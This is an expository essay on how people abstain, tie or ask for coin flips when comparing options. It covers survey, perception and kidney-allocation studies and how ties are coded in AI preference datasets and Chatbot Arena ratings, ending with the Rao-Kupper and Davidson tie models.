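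Keswani and colleagues count six participants who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments, and four who changed an opinion during the conversation, usually about whether a feature should matter. Flanigan and Si counted 18 using their broader list of signs, but six is probably closer to the number who would have used a coin-flip button if offered one.

### Fairness or relief

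McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people might choose a coin to be fair to the patients or to avoid having to choose. Participants may have thought it unfair to decide a life-or-death question on an arbitrary difference such as one drink. But the researchers take their model fits as a sign that people sometimes randomise largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps also to avoid responsibility for it. They cite earlier research in which people facing moral choices did not want to "play god" and preferred somebody or something else to take over.

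The model fits do not separate these explanations well. The both-good model best described 22 people, and a supporter of Broome could say that they flipped because both patients had strong claims. But psychologists have found that people choosing between two highly valued options avoid deciding to manage their distress. Both accounts predict coin flips on the same pairs. Similarly, a person who wants equal claims settled by lot and a person who sees no reason to prefer either patient would both fit the small-difference model.

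One of Keswani and colleagues' participants wanted a computer to "do the cold math" so as to "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". The same person also wanted the computer to weigh the criteria fairly, so the wish for relief can coexist with a wish for fairness. But a computer that ranks patients gives the weaker candidate no chance, and someone who wanted a lottery for the patients' sake would have objected to that.

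Economists have found that people also randomise when fairness to others is not at stake. In 2017 Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported an experiment in which participants chose between monetary gambles and answered some questions several times in a row, knowing they would repeat. Most changed their answer at least once, and some paid a small fee for a coin flip. They almost certainly remembered their earlier answers, so many seem to have varied them deliberately, perhaps to hedge or to avoid committing to one gamble.

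In 2019 Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl reported a related experiment in which people chose between uncertain prospects or left the choice to chance. They varied how attractive one prospect was, much as the small-improvement test does. An indifferent person should leave the choice to chance at only one level, because any improvement beyond that gives her a reason to choose. Many participants did so at several levels, which suggests that they either could not compare the prospects or preferred to randomise.

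These experiments show that people can prefer a coin flip without being concerned about fairness. They are weaker evidence about kidney allocation, where the stakes are much higher and fall on other people. A better test would give raters two ways to avoid choosing, a coin flip or a decision by an experienced committee. Raters who want relief from the decision should accept either, but those who think both patients deserve a chance should insist on the coin. Researchers could also offer a lottery weighted towards the patient with the stronger claim. Participants in the kidney studies had at most one way to avoid choosing, so their coin flips probably reflect indifference, conflict and principled refusal as well as a preference for a lottery.

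Fairness is also a reason to prefer a lottery only when people have claims, as when two patients need the same kidney. Draft replies have no claims, so a rater who asks for a coin flip between two of them is more likely to be indifferent or tired of deciding.

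## What raters do when they are allowed to abstain

The coin button in the kidney studies is one of several ways to let people avoid a choice. Opinion surveys offer "don't know", and some perception experiments offer "not sure". Answers like these remove some spurious preferences, but they also let a rater skip a comparison she could have judged with a little more effort. Survey researchers call this shortcut "satisficing", and many leave out the extra answer to discourage it.

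### The survey evidence

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) makes the best-known case against offering a "no opinion" answer. It analyses nine experiments that compared questions with and without that answer, in three household surveys conducted face to face and by telephone around 1990. Krosnick and colleagues did not find that leaving it out made people's answers less stable over time, or less responsive to changes in the question that ought to matter. Both effects would be expected if "no opinion" mainly attracted people who had no opinion, since they would have to guess without it. The answer was most common among people who had little education, put little effort into answering, or answered in secret instead of aloud, and it was also most common late in the survey.

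The last two patterns look like effects of fatigue and shortcuts. The effect of education is harder to interpret, because people with less schooling may also have fewer opinions about the policies that surveys cover.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the advice again online. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, but only a random half had a "don't know" button. People without the button skipped a question 10 times out of 19,240, or 0.05 per cent of the time. People with it said "don't know" or skipped 15 per cent of the time. Letting raters leave a comparison blank is therefore a poor substitute for a visible "don't know" button.

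"Don't know" was most common on the estate tax, at 38.5 per cent, and on capital gains tax, at 20 per cent. On the other six issues it ranged from about 6 to 13 per cent. People who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right chose "don't know" about twice as often as people who got four or five right.

Among people who gave an opinion, the button changed the balance of support by only about one point on average, which could easily be chance, as Krosnick and colleagues would expect. But the shifts were larger among the least informed. Without the button, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39 per cent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. If half of the least informed would have said "don't know" (Elkjær and Wlezien do not give the figure), the formula for forced answers implies that about 59 per cent of those people chose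 to keep the tax when they had to answer. That is close to an even split, and it was enough to hide a clear majority for abolishing the tax among the rest.

The button did not have this effect on capital gains tax, border security or vaccine mandates, where the least informed respondents still split evenly when they could say "don't know". Some people without a firm view may have answered based on whatever came to mind, and others may have used the button to save effort.

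Raters can also abstain to hide a view. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found that people can avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration by answering "don't know". A rater who favours younger patients but doesn't want to admit it could press "tie" for the same reason.

### Counting dots

In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether studies of image quality should offer a "not sure" option. Opinions about image quality are hard to check against the truth, so they used pictures of dots instead of photographs, which gave every question a right answer. One picture had 300 dots, the other had between 302 and 340, and crowdworkers said which had more. Each of the 254 participants answered 40 questions with a "not sure" button and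 40 without it, in random order. The researchers excluded 19 people, mostly to remove careless clicking, and counted each "not sure" as half a right answer and half a wrong one.

With the button, the share of right answers followed the true difference in dots more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.83 under forced choice. The standard curve for such data also fitted better. Participants rated the task as slightly less mentally demanding, with a median of 75 out of 100 instead of 77.5, but their overall workload score was 57.5 either way. The estimate of how many extra dots people need to notice a difference was slightly less precise with the button, with a 95 per cent interval 3.4 dots wide instead of 3.1.

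The "not sure" button removed few guesses. When the pictures had 300 and 302 dots, hardly anyone could tell them apart, yet only 64 of 464 answers were "not sure". The other 400 split 210 to 190, about what coin tosses would produce. People similarly report preferences between identical potato chips.

The counts also suggest that participants had some knowledge when they answered "not sure". Across all questions, they gave 6,092 right answers, 2,309 wrong ones and 931 "not sure" answers when they had the button. Without it, they gave 6,695 right answers and 2,637 wrong ones. If having the button changed nothing else about how they answered, the formula for forced answers implies that they got about 65 per cent of the "not sure" cases right when they had to guess. The margin of error is roughly 13 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from barely better than chance to almost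 80 per cent.

### When forcing a choice helps

These studies disagree less than they seem to. Whether forced answers from raters who would have abstained are useful depends on how much those answers resemble other raters' answers.

Suppose $N$ raters compare two options and a share $n$ of them would abstain if they could. Among the rest, one option leads by a margin $m$; a vote of 70 to 30 gives a margin of 0.4. When the abstainers have to choose, they favour the same option by $r$ times that margin. A lead is easier to detect the larger it is compared with chance variation, which is roughly the square root of the number of votes. This ratio is:

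$$\text{Forced choice: } \sqrt{N}\,m\,[(1-n) + nr] \qquad \text{Abstention allowed: } \sqrt{N}\,m\,\sqrt{1-n}$$

Forced choice therefore makes the leader easier to detect when

$$r > \frac{\sqrt{1-n} - (1-n)}{n}$$

The right-hand side is 0.49 if 10 per cent would abstain and 0.35 if 70 per cent would. So forcing a choice helps when the would-be abstainers lean the same way as everyone else by at least a third to a half of the usual margin.

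In the dot experiment, people who chose a side were right by a margin of 45 points, and the "not sure" cases imply a margin of about 30 when people had to guess. That makes $r$ about 0.66, so forced choice does slightly better on this measure, although the two ratios differ by only 2 per cent. The least informed respondents on the estate tax are at the other extreme. If half of them would have abstained, that half leaned the opposite way from those with an opinion, so $r$ is negative and forcing them to answer did harm. If would-be abstainers answer at random, $r$ is zero and forcing them only adds noise. Krosnick and colleagues' results suggest that $r$ was fairly high on their questions.

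The calculation assumes that developers want to know only which option leads. It does not help with a rater who thinks that patients should not be ranked by sex. Her forced answers may lean the same way as everyone else's without reflecting her view.

### Which options lose votes

Consumer research suggests that an abstention button may not take votes from both options in proportion, in which case dropping the abstentions would change the balance between them. Dhar (1997) argued that shoppers put off a purchase more often when the products are close in attractiveness than when one is clearly better. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found that a no-choice option takes more than a proportional share from products that are average on every feature, and from compromises between two extremes. A middling product is a safe pick for unsure shoppers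 who have to buy something, but many of them buy nothing if they are allowed to.

Suppose 100 raters compare a bland, competent answer with one that is brilliant in places and careless in others, and the bland one wins by 60 to 40. If 20 raters then abstain, in proportion from both sides, the vote becomes 48 to 32 and the bland answer still has 60 per cent. But if 16 of those 20 had picked the bland answer only because it was safe, and the other 4 had picked its rival, the vote becomes 44 to 36 and the bland answer's share falls to 55 per cent. Forced choice may therefore train a system to be blander than its raters want. The consumer studies concern products, though, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text.

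People may also contradict themselves less when they can defer. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) let some participants decline to choose from menus of headsets and made others pick one every time. According to Gerasimou, a co-author who found the same pattern with gift cards, the people who could defer chose more consistently. This may be partly because someone who skips the hard menus has fewer chances to pick X over Y, Y over Z and then Z over X.

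### How often people use the option

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked 193 crowdworkers to compare policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get a critical care bed. Each worker answered 21 questions and could say they were indifferent on any of them. Workers chose this option on 9 per cent of the questions, and only 46 per cent of workers ever used it.

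The reports of indifference must have come from a minority of raters, who used the option on about a fifth of their questions. If everyone had been equally likely to report indifference, about 86 per cent would have done so at least once. The raters who never used the option may have had clear preferences, or may have been in the habit of choosing.

Gerasimou found more indifference in an experiment with 138 people. They chose from 50 menus and had to pick at least one item from each, but could pick several. A model of a person with stable preferences described the choices of 100 participants reasonably well, and 83 of those 100 were indifferent between at least two items. When a menu had only two items, people chose both 16 per cent of the time.

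| Study | What people compared | Answer that avoided choosing | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElfresh and colleagues | Kidney patients | "Flip a coin" | 30% |
| Gerasimou | Two pairs of gift cards | Choose both | 16% |
| Elkjær and Wlezien | Support or opposition to a policy | "Don't know" | 15% |
| Jenadeleh and colleagues | Pictures of dots | "Not sure" | 10% |
| Johnston and colleagues | Hospital policies | Indifferent | 9% |

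The task explains some of this variation, but harder comparisons don't necessarily lead to more abstention. The hospital policies were much harder to compare than gift cards, because each came with 14 figures, such as the survival rate in every age group. Yet participants finished the whole questionnaire, including the instructions and three puzzles, in an average of 6.5 minutes, or less than 19 seconds per comparison. Many probably looked at one or two figures and picked the policy that did better on those. A complicated comparison can make it easier to choose, because there is always some difference to go by.

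Similarity matters within a single task too. In the last question, Johnston and colleagues asked participants to compare the two policies that the learning algorithms had recommended for them. About 20 per cent were indifferent, including some for whom the two policies were identical.

The wording of the abstain option affects who uses it. A rater who is torn between two hospital policies is not indifferent, so if the option is labeled "indifferent", she may pick a policy even though she would have pressed "not sure". A "flip a coin" button suits raters who want a lottery or do not care, but it may put off someone who thinks the decision deserves more thought.

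Pay is a third influence. Johnston and colleagues paid a flat $2.50 at the end, so people who worked faster earned more per hour whichever answer they gave. A careless rater therefore gains nothing from an abstention button, because she can click "A" just as quickly. If she switches to "tie", the data may even improve. Useful data is lost when conscientious people abstain but would have reached an opinion if the form had required one. If developers started rejecting work with too many ties, they would push both groups back to guessing.

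Gerasimou's payment rule gave people a reason to be honest. Everyone started with £2.40, and at the end the computer drew one of the 50 menus. A participant who had chosen every item on it received one at random and kept the £2.40. A participant who had chosen only some items picked one to take home, and lost £1.20 if it was not among her earlier choices. Claiming to like everything equally was therefore risky only for people who had a favourite. Three people chose everything on every menu anyway, and Gerasimou excluded them.

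The rule works because participants receive what they choose. Raters of chatbot answers usually don't receive the answer they pick, but developers could tell them that the system may use either answer after a "tie".

### Comparing question designs

Developers can let raters abstain in several ways. The added times below are rough estimates based on how much extra work each design requires from a rater.

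| Design | What it can separate | Cost in rater time |
|---|---|---|
| One "tie" button | Non-choice from preference | Almost none |
| "Equal", "both bad" and "cannot compare" | Indifference from conflict, if raters use the labels as intended | A few seconds on hard pairs, plus training |
| A scale of strength | Strong preferences from weak ones | A second or two on every pair |
| Abstention, then "which way do you lean?" | Complete indifference from a weak preference | One more question after each abstention |
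| A question about the rule | Principled refusal and lottery preference from the other kinds | A few minutes per rater |

A single "tie" button is easy to add and catches some of every kind of non-choice, but it doesn't record which kind the rater made. It can still be worth having, since Flanigan and Si found in their simulations that even one general "undecided" answer speeds up learning.

Separate buttons record more information, provided that raters interpret them the same way. "Cannot compare" could mean that a rater is torn, lacks the knowledge to judge, or objects to the question. "Both bad", which the public ranking site Chatbot Arena offers, describes the quality of the answers rather than the difference between them. A rater can find both answers bad and still think one is worse, so a "both bad" tick box alongside the comparison would lose less information than a button that replaces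 it. More buttons may also produce more abstentions, as extra versions of "no preference" did in the potato chip tests. A form can avoid this by showing one "no preference" button and asking for the reason only after a rater presses it.

A scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" fits weak preferences well. But its midpoint, if it has one, is just another "tie" option, so the scale doesn't distinguish torn raters from indifferent ones. Asking people how sure they are doesn't solve this either. When Elkjær and Wlezien asked about the estate tax, 79 per cent of those who answered said they felt fairly or extremely sure of their answer. Far more people chose "don't know" when it was offered than reported doubts after answering.

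Asking raters who abstain which way they lean can recover knowledge like that behind the "not sure" answers in the dot experiment. If a comparison takes 19 seconds, 15 per cent of raters abstain and the follow-up takes 5 seconds, the average comparison becomes only about 4 per cent longer. Developers need to store the lean separately from ordinary votes, because combining them would amount to forcing a choice in two steps. The follow-up also needs its own "no lean" answer. When Elkjær and Wlezien later repeated three of their questions and removed the "don't know" button for people who had previously had it, one respondent wrote to them that an answer about the estate tax was now "forced and therefore invalid".

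None of these buttons would identify a rater who wants cars to ignore sex, since she might press "equal", "cannot compare" or nothing at all. Developers could find out by asking raters about the rule itself, such as whether sex should ever count, or whether the system should draw lots between patients with equal claims. Raters need to answer only once, so a question that takes three minutes adds less than two seconds per comparison over 100 comparisons. Most of the work falls to the developers, who have to find out which features raters might object to and word the question so that "equally" has only one meaning. For chatbot answers, they could ask whether length or a friendly tone should decide between two answers that are otherwise the same. If most raters say no, the system should not learn to prefer either answer from votes on such pairs.

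## What ties in preference datasets mean

When a rater presses "tie", developers have to decide how to count it. They can drop it, count it as half a vote for each side, or keep it as a separate outcome. They can also remove the tie option, make raters choose, and record how weak the preference was. AI developers have tried all of these, so the same hesitation can affect different datasets in quite different ways.

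### What raters could answer

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and either picked the better clip or pressed "tie" or "can't tell". They were told to press "tie" only when the clips looked about the same, and to use "can't tell" sparingly, for clips they didn't understand or found hard to evaluate.

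A tie entered the database as an even split between the two clips, which is half-vote coding, while a "can't tell" never entered it. For a tie, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(A \text{ beats } B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

If a tie between two clips is labelled as a 50/50 preference, the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy loss is 0.69 when the clips have equal scores and 1.13 when their scores are 2 apart. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together.

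In one task, the system had to keep a pendulum upright, and raters were told to expect many ties in which it had already fallen. Both clips in those ties were equally bad. Counting each tie as half a vote for each clip works here because the model learned how bad a fall was from other comparisons, which paired a fallen pendulum with an upright one. Language-model datasets usually lack such comparisons. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so if both are bad, no vote ranks them below a good response to a different prompt.

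"Can't tell" mostly covered confusion, and a contractor who was torn between two goals had no way to say so. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let an expert call two options incomparable when neither dominates the other. Their model uses that answer to learn a reward with several dimensions.

Several large projects on language models instead required raters to choose one response. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes more than 1.4 million such comparisons. After choosing, raters said whether the response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure", an option that combines a faint preference with no preference.

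Meta kept the unsure votes in the training data, but its reward model had to separate two responses by more when the rater was surer. The loss for one vote is

$$-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}} - m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $m$ is a margin. Meta tried two sets of margins. Both gave unsure votes a margin of 0, and "significantly better" had a margin of 1 in one set and 3 in the other. With a margin of 0, the formula is ordinary Bradley-Terry. If two responses start with equal scores, an unsure vote pushes them apart with a force of 0.50, compared with 0.73 or 0.95 for a vote of "significantly better". An unsure rater therefore still has more than half the influence of a certain one.

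On new comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched 80.7 per cent of the "significantly better" votes but only 54.7 per cent of the unsure ones, where guessing would match about 50 per cent. Judging by the reward model's predictions, unsure raters seem to have chosen almost at random. This is some evidence against a strong shared habit, such as always picking the longer response, because a reward model trained on such votes could have learned the habit and predicted them better. It doesn't rule out habits that don't depend on the text, such as preferring the response on the right.

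The share of unsure votes rose sharply from batch to batch as the chat models improved, because raters increasingly had to choose between two good responses. Raters could not report a tie when Meta was training a model, but when it compared its finished models with competitors, it gave them a scale with "about the same" in the middle and reported the ties.

### Ties that nobody chose

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left out an "equally good" option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. They cited Llama 2 and the Anthropic project by Bai and colleagues as precedents. Raters at the data company Scale AI could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. They were to use the last option only when both responses were so bad that choosing the better one was pointless.

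Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings, discarded the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart, and rounded the average of the rest to a whole number. The result was 0 for 22 per cent of the remaining pairs. They excluded these from training as too uncertain.

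No rater answered 0. A negative and a positive answer can be within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, so where three answers were available, a result of 0 means that two raters slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. That could be a mild disagreement or three people guessing.

The procedure is poor at filtering out guesses, and adding raters lets more of them through. Suppose nobody has a preference and each rater picks one of the two "slightly better" answers at random. Three raters will all pick the same side 25 per cent of the time, and the pair goes into the training data as a unanimous slight preference. Because the procedure keeps only the three most similar answers, a pair with four raters looks unanimous whenever at least three agree, which happens 62.5 per cent of the time. With five raters, at least three always agree, so every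 such pair looks unanimous. A shared habit can also produce false unanimity. Three raters who each favour the same side 80 per cent of the time will all agree in 52 per cent of cases.

This weakens one argument for forcing a choice, which is that comparisons can reveal finer differences than ratings. Wang and colleagues, whose raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness, drew that conclusion because they found a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal ratings. They may be right, but random guesses would also have produced a "consistent" preference at least a quarter of the time, and more often where four or five people had judged the pair.

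In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters the same seven answers for a larger dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. They published the pairs that averaged 0 but did not train reward models on them. They also removed every pair for which even one rater said that neither response was valid. If each rater had a 5 per cent chance of giving that answer, this rule would remove 14 per cent of pairs with three raters and 23 per cent of pairs with five. The rule removes the pairs where the models did worst, so the published data make the responses look better than the raters found them.

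The newer dataset also suggests that the company managing the raters can influence how often they hesitate. Scale AI managed the raters for general questions, science and code, and their answers cluster around "better" on one side or the other. A company called Translated managed the raters for prompts in languages other than English, and their answers cluster around 0. The Scale AI raters may have had training that encouraged firm verdicts. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the responses differed less.

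Annotators for the MultiPref dataset, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each, could mark a pair as a tie. Those who picked a winner also said whether it was slightly or significantly better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the individual answers to separate pairs that most annotators called a tie from pairs on which annotators took opposite sides. The second group, which excluded pairs where every preference was slight, made up about 39 per cent of the dataset. In a sample of this group, annotators' different tastes in length and detail played a part in 38 per cent of pairs. Averaging the answers would not have separated the two groups, because both can average near zero.

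Zhang and colleagues then checked how reward models score agreed ties. On these pairs, Skywork, a publicly available model, gave the response it scored higher an average 76 per cent chance of winning, not far below the 84 per cent it gave when annotators agreed on a winner. A Bradley-Terry model that they trained on each annotator's answer separately gave lower averages, 58 and 67 per cent. All these averages have to be above 50 because they are for the higher-scored response, and small random errors would raise them a little. Still, training a chatbot with Skywork would push it firmly towards one of two responses that most annotators had called equal. Xu and colleagues argue that ties like these are not noise, since developers can learn from them where people do not mind which response they get.

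| Dataset | Answers offered | Comparisons without a clear winner | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A, B, "tie", "can't tell" | Many ties in the pendulum task | Ties as half-votes; "can't tell" left out |
| *Llama 2* | A or B, with four strengths down to "unsure" | A rising share of "unsure" votes | Kept as votes, with a margin of 0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | A or B, with three strengths; "neither valid" | 22% average 0 | Dropped from training |
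| HelpSteer3-Preference | The same seven answers | More near 0 for multilingual prompts | Published, but dropped from training |
| MultiPref | A or B, with two strengths; "tie" | Ties, plus 39% with raters on opposite sides | Every annotator's answer kept |
| Chatbot Arena | A, B, "tie", "both are bad" | 18.7% ties, 17.0% "both are bad" | Half-votes |

### Draws in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the last dataset in the table, ranks whole systems. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and then learns which models they were. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's paper, describes a plan to release 100,000 of these votes to other researchers, and much larger releases have followed.

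Rating systems for such votes come from games like chess, where a draw suggests that the players are about equally strong. In the Elo system, the expected score of model A against model B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the ratings. After each vote, A's rating changes by $K(y - E_A)$. Here $y$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose A has a rating of 1,200, B has 1,000 and $K$ is 10. A's expected score is 0.76, so A gains 2.4 points from a win and loses 2.6 from a draw. If a visitor asks for the capital of France and both models say Paris, the better model loses more than it would have gained by winning.

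In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether draws should be treated this way. They used three collections of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. In each collection, 30 to 40 per cent of the votes were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They predicted a draw if the gap between the two models' expected scores was within a cut-off, which they set using the first 5 per cent of the votes.

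They then repeated the exercise without updating the ratings after draws, but still used the ratings to predict draws. Accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, though it should have fallen if a draw were good evidence of equal ability. The average relative gain was 3.0 per cent for Elo, 1.1 per cent for Bradley-Terry, 0.7 per cent for Glicko-2 (another chess system) and 0.5 per cent for TrueSkill (Microsoft's system for matching online players). Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. Draw predictions also improved, so better win predictions did not come at their expense.

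These gains are small: with Bradley-Terry ratings, for example, accuracy on the search votes rose from 46.3 to 47.3 per cent. The more telling evidence is Tang and colleagues' finding that the size of the rating difference between two models hardly affected how often draws occurred. If draws reflected equal ability, they should be most common between models with similar ratings. Yet even among the tenth of votes with the largest differences, draws were only 4 to 11 per cent less likely than elsewhere.

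The query mattered more. Tang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35 per cent of votes are normally draws, nearly half of the votes on the easiest queries would be draws. Very subjective queries, such as requests for creative writing, produced fewer draws than average. Other queries showed no clear difference, so easy and objective questions explain only some of the draws.

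To see how this distorts a rating, suppose two models always tie on easy queries and the better one wins 75 per cent of the time on hard ones. If 30 per cent of the queries are easy, half-vote coding gives the better model 67.5 per cent of the vote and a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.73. If 60 per cent are easy, it gets 60 per cent of the vote and the gap falls to 0.41, though neither model has changed. Excluding ties gives a gap of 1.10 in both cases.

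Whether 1.10 is the better figure depends on what the rating is for. A developer who wants to know which model is more capable should probably ignore the draws on easy queries. Someone choosing a model for everyday questions might prefer the smaller gap, because it reflects how rarely they would notice a difference.

Half-vote coding works better where a tie means that two systems did the same thing. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, compared nine programs that detect toxic comments. When they rounded each program's output to yes or no, 88 per cent of the comparisons became ties. The Bradley-Terry ranking with half-votes still had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the programs' accuracy. However, a stable ranking needs more data when ties are common. If 88 per cent of comparisons are ties and the rest split two to one,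 establishing the leader with 95 per cent confidence takes about 280 comparisons, compared with about 31 if every comparison has a winner.

### When neither answer is good enough

Tang and colleagues treat a draw as a single outcome, but Arena visitors have two buttons for it. In a log of 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7 per cent were ties and 17.0 per cent were "both are bad". Together they are 35.7 per cent, so the draws Tang and colleagues studied probably include both. The two kinds of vote follow different patterns.

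*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed this log to test whether voters' standards change. It kept only the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that could not change, either because the developer had fixed the version or because anyone could download the same copy. Any trend in the votes on one of these pairs must come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

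Their model of a vote has three ingredients. The voter sees answers of quality $q_A$ and $q_B$ and has a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. She votes

$$\text{"both are bad" if } \max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better answer. (The model leaves out ties, which need a second threshold for differences too small to matter.) Suppose the answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks A. If her threshold rises to 7, she rejects both, although A is still better by the same amount.

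When raters compared the same two unchanged models over time, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1 per cent, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. The share of ties did not change, so the additional "both are bad" votes came from votes that would earlier have gone to one of the models.

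Voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. This share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in seven and a half months. The stronger model's share had fallen during the first months of the data, when there were few votes and few models, so the evidence for stability comes mainly from the later period.

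The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language, topic and difficulty, so harder prompts do not explain it. On easy English prompts it was 1.30 points a month. It also appeared in periods when the website did not change and among models whose answers stayed the same length. A change in who was voting does not explain it either. Voters tracked for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month, even on their first recorded vote.

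Chen and colleagues think voters judge each answer against the quality they have come to expect from AI. The Arena's models improved so much that one from August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6 per cent) as at the beginning (19.4 per cent). The votes cannot show whether people demanded more or just became better at spotting flaws. They also cannot separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months.

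### What half-votes discard

A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment that leaves open which answer is better. Half-vote coding turns it into a relative judgment that the answers are equal, which the voter did not express. It also loses the information that both answers were bad, because Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores and has no threshold for an acceptable answer.

Many of these voters probably had a preference. As more voters chose "both are bad" instead of a winner, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes stayed at about two thirds. If the voters' preferences had not changed, those who switched must also have favoured the stronger model by about two to one. Half-vote coding records them as evenly split.

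The resulting error grows as voters reject both answers more often. Suppose 64 per cent of votes have a winner and the stronger model gets two thirds of them. If every other vote counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's total is 60.7 per cent and the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.43. If 14 percentage points then move from decisive votes to "both are bad", the gap falls to 0.34. The weaker model appears to have gained ground, though voters who choose still prefer the stronger one by two to one. The decisive votes alone give a gap of 0.69 in both cases.

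The treatment of ties affects the order of the models much less. Chen and colleagues count both ties and "both are bad" votes as half-wins in their own ratings, which correlate at 0.999 with ratings from decisive votes only. A developer who only wants to rank many models can therefore use either method. The difference matters more to someone who interprets the size of a gap between models, compares gaps from different years, or wants to know whether either answer was any good.

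Chen and colleagues suggest asking, for every comparison, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Meta's raters did something similar for safety, picking the better response and recording whether each was safe. In 35 per cent of the safety data both responses were unsafe, and a plain comparison would have recorded only which of the two was preferred. Meta used the safety labels to train its safety reward model to recognise unsafe responses as well as rank them, which raised the share of unsafe responses it identified from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent.

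The first question should also have a "no preference" option, because a forced choice would bring back the spurious preferences that a tie button removes. Answers to the second question can drift, since a response that was acceptable in 2023 may not be acceptable a year later. Developers can measure that drift by regularly asking raters about the same old models. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it from the model's own change. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

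## Modelling ties, and what they change in training

Developers can give a tie its own probability instead of dropping it or splitting it into half-votes. Two statistical models do this, one published by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper in 1967 and the other by Roger Davidson in 1970. Since 2024, researchers have used both in training language models.

### Two models with a third outcome

The models are easier to read if we replace each option's score $s$ with its strength, $\lambda = e^{s}$. An option that scores 1.39 more than another is four times as strong, and Bradley-Terry predicts that it will get four votes in five.

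Rao and Kupper imagined a judge whose senses are too blunt to detect every difference. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, the judge names a winner only if the difference she perceives exceeds a threshold, and otherwise reports a tie. This gives

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \nu\lambda_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A + \nu\lambda_B)(\lambda_B + \nu\lambda_A)}$$

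When $\nu$ is 1, ties never happen and the model is Bradley-Terry. A larger $\nu$ means more ties, and $\log \nu$ is the judge's threshold in score units.

Davidson wanted to preserve a property of Bradley-Terry that this model loses, which is that A's wins and losses should be in the same ratio as the two strengths. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning (the square root of their product). His model is

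$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\delta\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\delta\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\delta\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

Here $\delta$ controls how common ties are, and 0 gives Bradley-Terry.

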